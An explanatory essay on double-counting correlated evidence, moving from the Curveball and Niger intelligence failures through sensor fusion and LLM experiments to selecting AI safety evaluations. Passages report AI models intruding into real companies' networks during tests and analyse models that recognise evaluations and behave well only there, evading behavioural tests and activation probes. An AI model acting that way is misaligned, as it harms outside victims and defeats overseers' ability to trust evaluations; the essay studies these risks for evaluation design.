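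CIA weapons analysts knew how much depended on Curveball. They had also heard that he drank and was hard to manage, and that satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile laboratories supposedly took. They suggested that Iraq had built the wall to deceive them. Other officials didn't know how little other evidence there was. One CIA division chief recalled that a foreign official told him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that other evidence supported the judgment.

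The CIA first interviewed Curveball in March 2004, then withdrew all his reports. He had claimed to be present at a fatal accident at a weapons site in 1998, but by the time of the withdrawal the CIA had travel records showing that he was outside Iraq when it happened.

Curveball's account also affected the agencies' judgment about chemical weapons. An analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times said that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" their confidence about biological ones. Anyone who treated the two judgments as independent signs of Iraqi rearmament would have counted Curveball's account twice.

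### The Niger documents

The second case concerned a claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. It reached the US government by several routes:

| Route | Apparent contribution | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign service's reports to the CIA, 2001–2002 | Details of a sale, including the text of an agreement | Forged documents |
| An Italian journalist's papers, October 2002 | Documentary proof | The forged documents themselves |
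| A French official's statement, November 2002 | A second government's judgment | Initially, the same documents |
| A British government dossier, September 2002 | A third government's judgment | Undisclosed sources that Britain considered separate |

The foreign service was widely reported to be Italian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. When the journalist's papers reached the US embassy in Rome, CIA analysts did not ask for copies, because they believed they already had the text. They took the resemblance to mean that there was nothing new to examine, when it might have alerted them to a common origin.

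A State Department analyst was suspicious of the papers as soon as he saw them. The International Atomic Energy Agency received copies in early 2003 and quickly identified them as forgeries. One paper referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the earlier reports that April and decided the remaining evidence was too weak to support the claim.

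In January 2003, President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium. The CIA had persuaded the White House to remove a similar claim from a speech three months earlier and had told Congress that Britain was exaggerating. Bush's attribution to Britain gave the claim another government's authority.

People still dispute whether Britain's evidence was independent. Talking Points Memo argued that many of the foreign reports and judgments came from the same forgeries, and quoted a Senate report saying that France had based its initial assessment on them. But Britain claimed that it had intelligence from several sources and didn't have the forged papers when it made its assessment. The Independent reported that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was still checking whether documents it had received were false, but trusted another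 source. In a written answer to Parliament in November 2004, the government stood by the claim and noted that Lord Butler's official review had upheld it. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, had found no evidence that Iraq sought African uranium in the 1990s. Without knowing who Britain's sources were, an outsider can't tell how many separate pieces of evidence it had.

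### Sourcing rules

US agencies later adopted stricter rules on sources. Intelligence Community Directive 206, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysts to cite the reports they use and describe what affects each source's credibility, such as access to the information, motives and possible bias. It also calls for a summary of the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses, including which sources matter most to the main judgments.

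Such a summary would have made it hard to describe Curveball as "multiple sensitive sources". It might not have exposed the Niger forgeries, because analysts can disclose a report's origin only if they know it, and foreign services often conceal where their reports come from.

Agencies also need to identify everything that relied on a bad report. The Pentagon had warned about the exile group's informant but never withdrew his report, which then reappeared in the 2002 estimate. The Pentagon later began attaching such warnings to the original reports. In 2005 the agencies still had no system for tracking which finished assessments depended on which sources.

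### Sensors that exchange estimates

Sensor networks can also count the same measurement more than once. Suppose stations A and B each measure an aircraft's position along a line, with independent errors of variance 4. A sends its estimate to B, which averages the two and correctly reports a variance of 2. B then sends the average back to A. If A combines it with its own reading as though the two were independent, A will report a variance of 1.33. The true variance is 2.22, because A's original reading now has two-thirds of the weight. Further exchanges would push the reported variance towards zero, although no combination of two such readings can have a true variance below 2.

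Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a remedy, covariance intersection, in 1997. Let a and b be two estimates, which may have several coordinates, with covariance matrices $P_a$ and $P_b$. The combined estimate c and its covariance $P_c$ are:

$$P_c^{-1}=\omega P_a^{-1}+(1-\omega)P_b^{-1}$$
$$c=P_c\left[\omega P_a^{-1}a+(1-\omega)P_b^{-1}b\right]$$

The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and the user usually chooses it to minimize $P_c$. The weights in covariance intersection add up to 1, so combining an estimate with a copy of itself changes nothing. The formula for independent estimates instead gives each estimate a weight of 1.

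The combined covariance doesn't understate the error as long as neither station understates its own, however correlated the two errors are, and even if they are identical. This is because the square of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squares.

Covariance intersection discards information when the errors are independent. In the example with A and B, it would give a variance of 4, the same as for one station. It helps more when sensors have different strengths. If one has a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and the other has the reverse, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in each direction. If the errors were known to be independent, the variance could be 0.8. A variant called split covariance intersection discards less information by separately treating the part of the error known to be independent.

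For normal distributions, covariance intersection is the same as the logarithmic pooling used for experts' probabilities. Applying the same weighting to likelihood ratios would give two positive results in the running example a combined ratio of 8, the same as for one positive result. But covariance intersection's guarantee does not extend to yes-or-no tests. In the example, the tests' individual error rates are compatible with a combined ratio as low as 6.

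### Do people discount repeats?

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann published an experiment in 2019 that measured how well people account for a shared source. Participants estimated an unknown number from clues generated by four computers. They saw the first computer's clue directly, but for each of the other three they saw only the average of its clue and the first computer's.

Suppose the first clue is 200 and the other three are 100. The participant sees the first clue unchanged and each of the others averaged with it, so the four visible numbers are 200, 150, 150 and 150. The best estimate is the average of the original clues, 125, which the participant can work out by undoing each average. Averaging the visible numbers gives 162.5, because the first clue then has five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

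Many participants made this mistake, but others corrected for the overlap almost completely. Participants did better when Enke and Zimmermann simplified the task or drew attention to the overlap, which suggests that the main difficulty was noticing the problem rather than doing the arithmetic.

Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil studied the same problem with written claims in 2019. Their participants were as confident in a conclusion when its supporting sources all relied on one primary source as when they drew on several independent ones. Participants did this even right after saying that independent sources would be more convincing. The researchers called this effect the illusion of consensus.

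In 2022, Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes found that the illusion depended partly on whether people understood that the primary sources were independent. When the experimenters made this clear, participants generally gave independent sources more weight. People may therefore need to be told where each report came from and which sources are independent, but Curveball's readers were told neither.

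### Counting each source once

Telling people or language models to count each source only once is an obvious remedy, but separate reports from one source can still add information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this instruction on puzzles with known correct probabilities. Each puzzle has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, each of which sends three reports. A source is right with probability a, and each report reverses the source's answer with probability e. Three agreeing reports from one source have a likelihood ratio of:

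$$LR=\frac{a(1-e)^3+(1-a)e^3}{(1-a)(1-e)^3+ae^3}$$

Shao and colleagues kept each report's accuracy at 65% but varied the correlation between reports from the same source. The last column below applies the resulting ratios to a prior probability of 5%:

| Correlation between reports | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 | 25% |
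| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 9% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the source's accuracy, a, is about 75%, and each report reverses the source's answer about 20% of the time. Extra reports help correct the reversals but not the source's own mistakes, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds a/(1 − a), or about 3, however many reports agree. Repeated interviews with Curveball could likewise have corrected a translator's errors, but agreement among the interviews was weak evidence that he was honest.

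Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 puzzles, with all the probabilities needed for an exact answer. They then repeated the puzzles with an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. The table shows how much the instruction reduced the average squared distance from the correct probability, so a negative number means that it made the answers worse:

| Model | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
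|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Opus and Sol gave almost exactly the right answers without the instruction, and following it faithfully made them discard useful evidence. Haiku tended to overcount agreeing reports, counting three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones, so the instruction helped it when the correlation was high.

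Luna improved for a different reason. Without the instruction, it often repeated the prior. The instruction made it use more of the evidence, but it still almost never gave the rule's answer when that differed from the prior. Checking whether a model obeys the instruction therefore does not show whether the instruction helps.

A gentler note did almost no harm to any of the four models. It explained that copies add nothing but that different original reports from one source may add something, and it warned against both overcounting and undercounting. The count-once instruction still helped Haiku more than the note did at correlations of 0.6 and 1, so the better choice depends on the model and the evidence.

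The puzzles were easier than real assessments because the models were given the exact dependence. With this full information, Opus and Sol both matched the exact answer on all 998 puzzles. When Shao and colleagues replaced the key probabilities with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus matched it on 319 and Sol on 435. Some of this decline was unavoidable because the exact answer used numbers that the models no longer had.

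### Two disclosures and one contractor

Meta and Google each disclosed in 2026 that a model had intruded on outside companies during tests involving the same AI security-testing contractor, Irregular. No matter how many news outlets repeated a disclosure, they added no new observations of the model's behaviour.

The disclosures provide two observations of capability, because two models from different developers got into real systems. They may provide fewer observations of propensity. A model might attack a real company because the test presented it as a simulated target, or because the instructions were unclear about which targets were allowed. Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5, for example, included some signs that it was a simulation and others that it was real. If Irregular gave the Meta and Google models the same misleading setup, both could have intruded for the same reason.

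A shared contractor does not prove a shared setup, but an example with invented numbers shows how much a shared setup could matter. In this example, the hypothesis that leading models tend to break into systems they know to be real has a prior of 5%, and a test has a 30% chance of being misleading. If the hypothesis is true, a model intrudes with probability 0.8. If it is false, a model intrudes with probability 0.8 in a misleading test and 0.05 in a sound one.

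| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| One intrusion | 2.9 | 13% |
| Two intrusions, separate setups | 8.5 | 31% |
| Two intrusions, one shared setup | 3.3 | 15% |
| Two intrusions, shared setup known to be misleading | 1 | 5% |
| Two intrusions, shared setup known to be sound | 256 | 93% |

When the two disclosures share a setup, together they provide about as much evidence about propensity as 1.1 independent observations. Finding out whether the setup was misleading would change the probability far more than a third disclosure from the same kind of test would.

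To count the observations properly, an investigator would need to know whether the tests used the same network, access rules and instructions, and whether each model's reasoning identified its targets as real. Test records would also show how many other models went through the same tests without intruding. Without those details, a regulator should count the first disclosure as one observation of propensity and the second as anything from almost nothing to another full observation.

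## Choosing evaluations for what they add

Incremental diagnostic value is what a further test adds once the earlier results are known. A developer with the budget for one more evaluation could learn more from a less accurate one if the most accurate one available makes the same errors as the evaluations already run.

### Information from a second test

Suppose a developer has the result of the running example's evaluation and can add one of two others. One is a near-copy with the same sensitivity (0.8) and specificity (0.9), and its results correlate at 0.75 with the original evaluation's in both groups. The other uses a different method and is less accurate, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, but its errors are independent of the original evaluation's.

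| Results | Near-copy, dangerous | Near-copy, harmless | Different method, dangerous | Different method, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 76% | 7.75% | 56% | 2% |
| Only the first positive | 4% | 2.25% | 24% | 8% |
| Only the second positive | 4% | 2.25% | 14% | 18% |
| Both clean | 16% | 87.75% | 6% | 72% |

On its own, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8 on the near-copy and 3.5 on the different method. But among systems the first evaluation flagged, the near-copy flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 77.5% of the harmless ones, so its ratio falls to 1.2. The different method's ratio is still 3.5. If the prior probability of danger is 5%, a positive result on the first evaluation raises it to 29.6%. A second positive from the near-copy raises it to 34%, while one from the different method raises it to 60%.

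The ratio for one result can mislead, because the near-copy is as informative as ever when it disagrees with the first evaluation. A clean result after a positive one has a ratio of 0.22, the same as on its own. The trouble is that the near-copy clears only 17% of the systems that the first evaluation flagged, while the different method clears 65% of them. Conditional mutual information allows for this by averaging over all the possible results:

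$$I(D;R_2\mid R_1)=\sum_{d,\,r_1,\,r_2}P(d,r_1,r_2)\,\log_2\frac{P(r_2\mid d,r_1)}{P(r_2\mid r_1)}$$

Here d is either "dangerous" or "harmless", and the answer is the average number of bits that the second result provides about danger when the first is already known. At a prior of 5%:

| Second test | Information on its own | Information after the first evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.089 bits | 0.009 bits |
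| Different method | 0.039 bits | 0.030 bits |

The near-copy is the better test on its own, but the different method adds more than three times as much.

### How medicine judges an added test

Medical researchers often report how much a new test increases the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. In the example, the first evaluation has an AUC of 0.85. Adding the near-copy raises it to 0.873, and adding the different method raises it to 0.915. Critics object that the AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including many that no doctor would use, and that a new test hardly raises it once the existing tests are good. The AUC also depends only on how the scores rank patients, so it can be high even when the predicted probabilities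 are far too extreme.

Pencina and colleagues proposed the net reclassification index in 2008 as a more practical measure. It counts how many people a new test moves across a decision threshold, up or down:

$$NRI=\left[P(\text{up}\mid D)-P(\text{down}\mid D)\right]+\left[P(\text{down}\mid \text{not }D)-P(\text{up}\mid \text{not }D)\right]$$

Suppose the developer withholds any system with at least a 10% probability of danger. Using the first evaluation alone, it withholds the systems that evaluation flags. If the near-copy then clears a flagged system, the probability of danger falls to 8.6% and the developer releases it. This happens to 4% of dangerous systems and 2.25% of harmless ones. The index is therefore −0.04 + 0.0225 = −0.0175, so the near-copy appears to make decisions worse.

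But among 1,000 systems, the developer would release 2 more dangerous ones and 21 more harmless ones. A 10% threshold implies that missing one dangerous system is as bad as nine false alarms, so the change is a slight improvement. The index has the wrong sign because it weights the two groups equally, regardless of how rare danger is or how bad each error is. Hilden and Gerds showed in 2014 that the index can also improve when a useless test is added to a model, if the resulting model is badly calibrated.

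Decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, avoid the weighting problem. For a threshold t and N systems, they plot the net benefit:

$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{N}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The second term converts false alarms into the equivalent number of missed dangerous systems. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 systems at three thresholds:

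| Threshold for withholding | First evaluation only | With the near-copy | With the different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38.1 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| 10% | 29.4 | 29.8 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 16.3 | 19.6 | 23.3 |

At a threshold of 10%, no result on the different method would change the developer's decision, even though that method is more informative. A system that is positive on the first evaluation and clean on the different method has a 13.6% probability of danger, which is above the threshold, and one with the opposite results has a 3.9% probability, which is below it. A test like this can still help with other decisions, such as which safeguards a system needs.

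A decision curve doesn't show which threshold is right, and it leaves out the cost of testing unless someone subtracts it. It also depends on how common danger is, so a developer who calculates it from a sample with many positive controls has to reweight the results.

Adding a test can do harm if the developer combines the results badly. Fanshawe and colleagues describe early work by Hershey and colleagues, who found that extra testing makes some diagnostic sequences worse. In the example, using the different method under an OR rule would catch 47 of the 50 dangerous systems instead of 40, but it would also raise false alarms from 95 to 266. At the 10% threshold, the net benefit would fall from 29.4 to 17.4.

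### The common factor in benchmark scores

Choosing evaluations this way requires data on how they overlap. Most of the public data concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers give to many models. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, a statistical method called factor analysis can estimate how much of the variation in scores a single common factor would explain.

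*Safetywashing* (2024) tested dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The paper cautioned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

Later studies found a strong common factor in capability benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks to one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 65.6%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

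The share of variation that one component explains depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Using four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one component explained 92% among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but mixing old and new models does inflate the correlations, because later models do much better than early ones at everything.

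Safety benchmarks have less in common. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight of them. One factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. The three were how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, so a developer who has run one learns little about a model's general strictness from the other. Both correlated negatively with a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

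Benchmarks for AI agents agree even less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three, one each for recognising unsafe conduct in records, resisting planted instructions and refusing harmful tasks. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Two of them seemed to trade off in a small sample, with a correlation of −0.64 among the first seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models.

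### Why correlation across models is not enough

These correlations don't measure conditional dependence, because they mix shared errors with real differences between models. Separating the two would require knowing which models are dangerous, which nobody knows for most benchmarked models.

Two evaluations can also have a low correlation across all systems but miss many of the same dangerous ones. In the running example, two evaluations with independent errors have a correlation of 0.20 across all 1,000 systems. If their correlation among the 50 dangerous systems rose from 0 to 0.5, the overall correlation would rise only to 0.23, because dangerous systems are too rare to affect it much. But the share of dangerous systems that both evaluations miss would triple, from 4% to 12%.

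Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, came closer to separating errors from real differences. They collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then tested whether benchmarks rank models more similarly when they are meant to measure the same concept or when they share a scoring method. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, shared use of a language model as judge strongly predicted similar rankings. Once they accounted for that, being meant to measure the same concept did not predict more similar rankings.

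One refusal benchmark with multiple-choice answers ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks that use a judge. This is a reason to suspect that two evaluations with the same kind of grader share errors, even if their subjects differ. It doesn't prove that they do, since writing a free answer may draw on different abilities from picking an option.

Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to what it would add. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, was more closely related to reasoning scores than to other bias scores, so a developer who adds BBQ to a set of reasoning tests may only be measuring reasoning again.

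### What a clean benchmark can show

Even an evaluation that overlaps with nothing else may be too small to add much. Kaur calculates how many prompts a benchmark needs before a clean result means anything. Suppose a risky model gives harmful answers to a share $p_u$ of prompts and an acceptable model to a smaller share $p_s$. The likelihood ratio of n independent prompts with no harmful answer is $[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)]^n$. To bring it down to a target τ, the developer needs:

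$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u-p_s}$$

The answer depends on harm rates that Kaur assumes rather than measures. The calculations take an acceptable model to be half as harmful as a risky one, and use 1% as a working rate for a risky leading model, based on sparse published estimates. The table applies them to AdvBench's 520 prompts, starting from a 5% probability that the model is risky:

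| Assumed harm rate of a risky model | Prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 | Ratio of a clean AdvBench run | Probability that the model is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 0.77 | 3.9% |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 0.97 | 4.9% |

A clean run is strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. If a risky model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, one harmful answer in 520 still favours the acceptable hypothesis, with a likelihood ratio of 0.15, because a risky model would give about five on average. Comparing rates this way suits only harms whose rate matters. If one harmful answer would prove that the model has a forbidden capability, the developer should instead test the hypothesis that it has that capability.

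If releasing a risky model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the prior odds of risk are $O_0$, a clean result justifies release when its likelihood ratio is at most the target $τ = 1/(L\,O_0)$. With L equal to 100 and a 5% prior probability of risk, the ratio must be at most 0.19. Reaching that ratio takes about 330 prompts if the harm rate is 1%, and about 33,000 if it is 0.01%.

Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the probabilities that a whole testing campaign draws out harm from a risky model and from an acceptable one:

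| Procedure, with illustrative rates | Finds harm in a risky model | Finds harm in an acceptable model | Ratio if nothing is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.77 |
| One discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Five undiscriminating campaigns | 90% each | 85% each | 0.13 |

One discriminating campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts at the 0.1% rate. The undiscriminating campaign succeeds just as often against risky models, but it also succeeds against most acceptable ones, so a success is weak evidence of risk. A reported attack success rate doesn't show which kind of campaign was run. Wang and colleagues found a similar flaw in a benchmark that asks models to label records of agents' conduct as safe or unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" would earn a higher headline score than five of 21 real models, even though that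 answer would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Several campaigns count as separate trials only if each uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the others. If a tester writes a hundred prompts, each in response to the model's previous answer, they count as one trial. Restarting doesn't make the campaigns separate if the model detects that every one is a test.

Prompts written from shared templates are not independent either. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers within a template. In the earlier example of 25 prompts per template, this reduced 520 prompts to 153. At the 1% harm rate, the likelihood ratio of a clean AdvBench run would then be 0.46 instead of 0.07, leaving a 2.4% probability that the model is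 risky. Kaur calls using the reduced count a rough approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

Adding new templates adds more information than writing more prompts from existing ones. Doubling the number of templates would raise the effective number of prompts from 153 to 306, while doubling the number of prompts per template would raise it only to 176.

### One different reviewer or many similar ones

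The same choice arises when AI systems audit other AI systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model from reliability engineering to compare adding similar reviewers with adding a different one. A fault escapes if every reviewer misses it, including the audited system's own checks. Reviewers built on the same components all miss a fault together with probability γ. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. The probability that a fault escapes k such reviewers is:

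$$P(\text{escape})=\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,q^k$$

As k grows, the second term disappears but γ remains. Now suppose the audited system misses a fault with probability $p_A$ and one differently built auditor independently misses it with probability $p_B$. The fault escapes both with probability $p_Ap_B$, so the single different auditor beats any number of similar ones when

$$p_A\,p_B<\gamma$$

The different auditor does not have to be very good. If the audited system misses 10% of faults and γ is 9%, an auditor that misses 89% of faults is still better than an unlimited number of copies.

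No real auditor is completely independent, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also assign values to several degrees of similarity. Each reviewer in the table misses 10% of faults on its own:

| Added reviewers | Faults that escape |
|---|---|
| Any number using the same model and tools | At least 9.0% |
| Any number using a different version of the model, with shared tools or hosting | At least 7.0% |
| One with a different vendor, model family and tools | 4.9% |
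| One with no shared AI components | 1.4% |
| One with fully independent errors | 1.0% |

These are assumed values, not measured failure rates. The figure for a different vendor comes from Kohli's panel of nine language-model judges, which classified sentences rather than auditing. The minimum of γ may also be too pessimistic, because we can't tell from correlations between pairs of reviewers whether all similar reviewers miss certain faults or are just less likely to spot them. At the correlation found in Kohli's panel, nine similar reviewers would miss 4.6% of faults in the first case but only 0.9% in the second. Telling the cases apart requires data on three or more reviewers examining the same faults.

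The model also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would appear perfect. A developer comparing auditors should measure both misses and false alarms.

### A procedure for choosing

The developer can start by listing the common causes that could affect its current evaluations, such as a shared grader, scaffold or threat model, and grouping the evaluations by cause. One evaluation can belong to several groups. The findings of Desai and colleagues suggest that two tests of different subjects belong together if the same model grades both. A new evaluation outside the crowded groups is the most promising candidate, but the grouping can't show how much it would add.

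To find out what a candidate evaluation adds, the developer should run it on positive controls and look mainly at the controls that the current evaluations miss. In the running example, the first evaluation would miss 10 of 50 controls. On average, the near-copy would catch 2 of those 10 and the different method 7. With only 10 controls, these catch rates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 3% to 56% for the near-copy and 35% to 93% for the different method. The developer also needs to count new false alarms. Of every 900 harmless systems that the first evaluation clears, the near-copy would flag about 22 and the different method 180.

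The best evaluation to add next is the one with the greatest conditional gain for its cost. If gain is measured in bits, the different method is the better choice unless it costs more than 3.4 times as much as the near-copy. If the developer knows its threshold for withholding a system, the gain in net benefit is a better measure. At a 20% threshold, the different method adds a net benefit of 7.0 per 1,000 systems and the near-copy adds 3.3, so the different method is worth about twice the price. The developer has to recalculate the gains after each addition, because a candidate that was valuable before may now be redundant.

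Choosing evaluations one at a time can miss tests that are useful only together. For example, checking a grader on transcripts with known answers provides no evidence about danger by itself, but it can greatly change what that grader's results imply about danger. The developer should therefore also consider checks on common causes, such as a shared grader, and assess them together with the results they would help interpret.

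Some candidates take almost no extra work because they use answers the developer already has. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for models that failed easy items while passing hard ones, a pattern that doesn't show in a total score. They told models to be extra cautious on only some of a benchmark's items. At a 10% false alarm rate, the check caught at least 80% of these models, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 8 for this kind of manipulation. The check is less suited to a model that is more cautious on every item, and a model that hides its behaviour without being told to might be harder to catch.

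Shortening existing tests can also free money for different ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a model's full score on several benchmarks from about ten items, chosen based on the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. However, they dropped items on which all the models gave the same result, since these can't help rank those models. A dangerous model could fail an item that every current model passes, so a developer should check a shortened test against positive controls before relying on it.

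## A worked assessment of one model

Suppose a developer wants to release a model as a programming agent. The harm being assessed is that the model breaks into another company's network without being told to. The case and all its inputs are invented, including the priors, the tests' error rates and how their errors overlap.

| Part of danger | Prior | Results | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 20% | Two positive hacking tests and a positive human-uplift trial | The hacking tests share a scaffold |
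| Propensity, if the model is capable | 10% | Four clean behavioural tests and a clean test of internal activations | A model with the propensity may recognise all four behavioural tests |
| Opportunity | 50% | None | – |

Before any testing, the probability of danger is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%.

### Capability

Each hacking test has the running example's sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because of the shared scaffold, so two positives have a joint likelihood ratio of 13.1, instead of the 64 they would have if the errors were independent.

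The human-uplift trial compares people who attack a practice network with the model's help and people who attack it without. A positive result has a ratio of only 3, because it also depends on the participants' own skill. But the trial doesn't use the scaffold, and its errors are independent of the hacking tests'. The prior odds of capability are 1 to 4, so:

$$\frac14\times13.1\times3=9.8$$

Odds of 9.8 to 1 are a probability of 91%. Multiplying the separate ratios would give odds of 48 to 1, or 98%.

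The trial adds more evidence than a third hacking test on the same scaffold would. If the scaffold makes all such tests give the same result for half of all models, three positives have a joint ratio of 13.0, so the third adds nothing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon, partly because realistic evaluations are often slow and costly.

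### Propensity

Each behavioural test gives the model a chance to enter a network without permission. The error rates are those of the earlier example of models that recognise tests: a 0.3 chance that a model with the propensity recognises the whole suite, an 80% detection rate per test otherwise, and no false alarms. Four clean results therefore have a ratio of:

$$0.3+0.7\times0.2^4=0.30$$

Multiplying the four separate ratios would give 0.037.

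The remaining test looks for signs of a harmful plan in the model's internal activations. It catches half of the models with the propensity, whether or not they recognise the suite, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result therefore has a ratio of 0.5. The prior odds of propensity in a capable model are 1 to 9:

$$\frac19\times0.30\times0.5=0.017$$

That is a probability of 1.6%. Plain multiplication gives 0.2%.

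### One probability of danger

No test concerns opportunity, so it stays at 50%. If the propensity results carry no information about capability, the developer can multiply the three updated probabilities:

| | Allowing for dependence | Plain multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 91% | 98% |
| Propensity, if capable | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Opportunity | 50% | 50% |
| Danger | 0.75% | 0.10% |

After eight results, the probability of danger has fallen only from 1% to 0.75%. Someone who multiplied all the ratios would think it had fallen tenfold.

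Multiplying the likelihood ratios as if the tests were independent overstates the model's capability, because the two hacking tests share false positives, and understates its propensity, because the four behavioural tests share false negatives.

These errors do not cancel, because capability was already likely. Multiplying the ratios for the two hacking tests makes their combined ratio almost five times too large, but a probability of 91% cannot rise much. The probability of propensity is close to zero, where odds and probability are nearly equal, so a ratio that is eight times too small makes the probability about eight times too small. Even if the prior for capability were 1%, double counting would raise the posterior from 28% to 66%, a factor of only 2.3.

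### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Input | Values tried | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recognising the behavioural suite | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.25% to 1.5% |
| Prior for propensity | 5% to 20% | 0.36% to 1.6% |
| Opportunity | 25% to 75% | 0.37% to 1.1% |
| Prior for capability | 5% to 50% | 0.55% to 0.80% |
| Correlation between the hacking tests | 1 to 0 | 0.71% to 0.81% |

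The developer would gain almost nothing from carefully studying how the hacking tests overlap, because the two extreme correlations give nearly the same answer.

The chance that the model recognizes a test has the widest effect, and nobody has measured it for dangerous models. It may not be small, because according to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a model does not need to identify a test with certainty to behave differently in it. Any systematic difference between tests and real use, such as the structure of the prompts, could be enough.

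Scores from existing models can't answer the question either. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared several models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between evaluations. Many pairs meant to measure the same thing correlated strongly, but two tests of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) did not. Correlations across models also don't show whether a dangerous model would pass every test.

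### If recognition also defeats the activation test

The calculation so far assumes that the activation test works equally well on models that recognise the suite. That may be too generous, since a model that has decided to behave well may form no harmful plan for the test to find. If the activation test always misses such models, the joint ratio for all five clean results is:

$$0.3+0.7\times0.2^4\times0.5=0.30$$

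The clean activation result then adds almost nothing, and the probability of danger doubles to 1.5%.

| Chance of recognition | Danger, activation test unaffected | Danger, activation test defeated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| 0.3 | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In the bottom right cell, danger is almost three times as likely as before testing, although the model passed every propensity test. The capability results raised the probability of danger more than the propensity results lowered it.

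The activation test matters so much because, among capable models that have the propensity and pass all four behavioural tests, 99.6% recognised the suite. The test's sensitivity to those models is therefore almost the only thing about it that affects the answer.

The developer could measure that sensitivity by running the activation test on 20 positive controls trained to recognise the suite and behave well on it. Suppose the chance of recognition is 0.3. If the test caught 10 of the 20, the estimated probability of danger would stay at 0.75%, with a range of 0.4% to 1.1% across the 95% confidence interval for the test's sensitivity. If it caught none, the range would be 1.2% to 1.5%. Running four more behavioural tests instead would lower the estimate only from 0.747% to 0.744% if all four results were clean.

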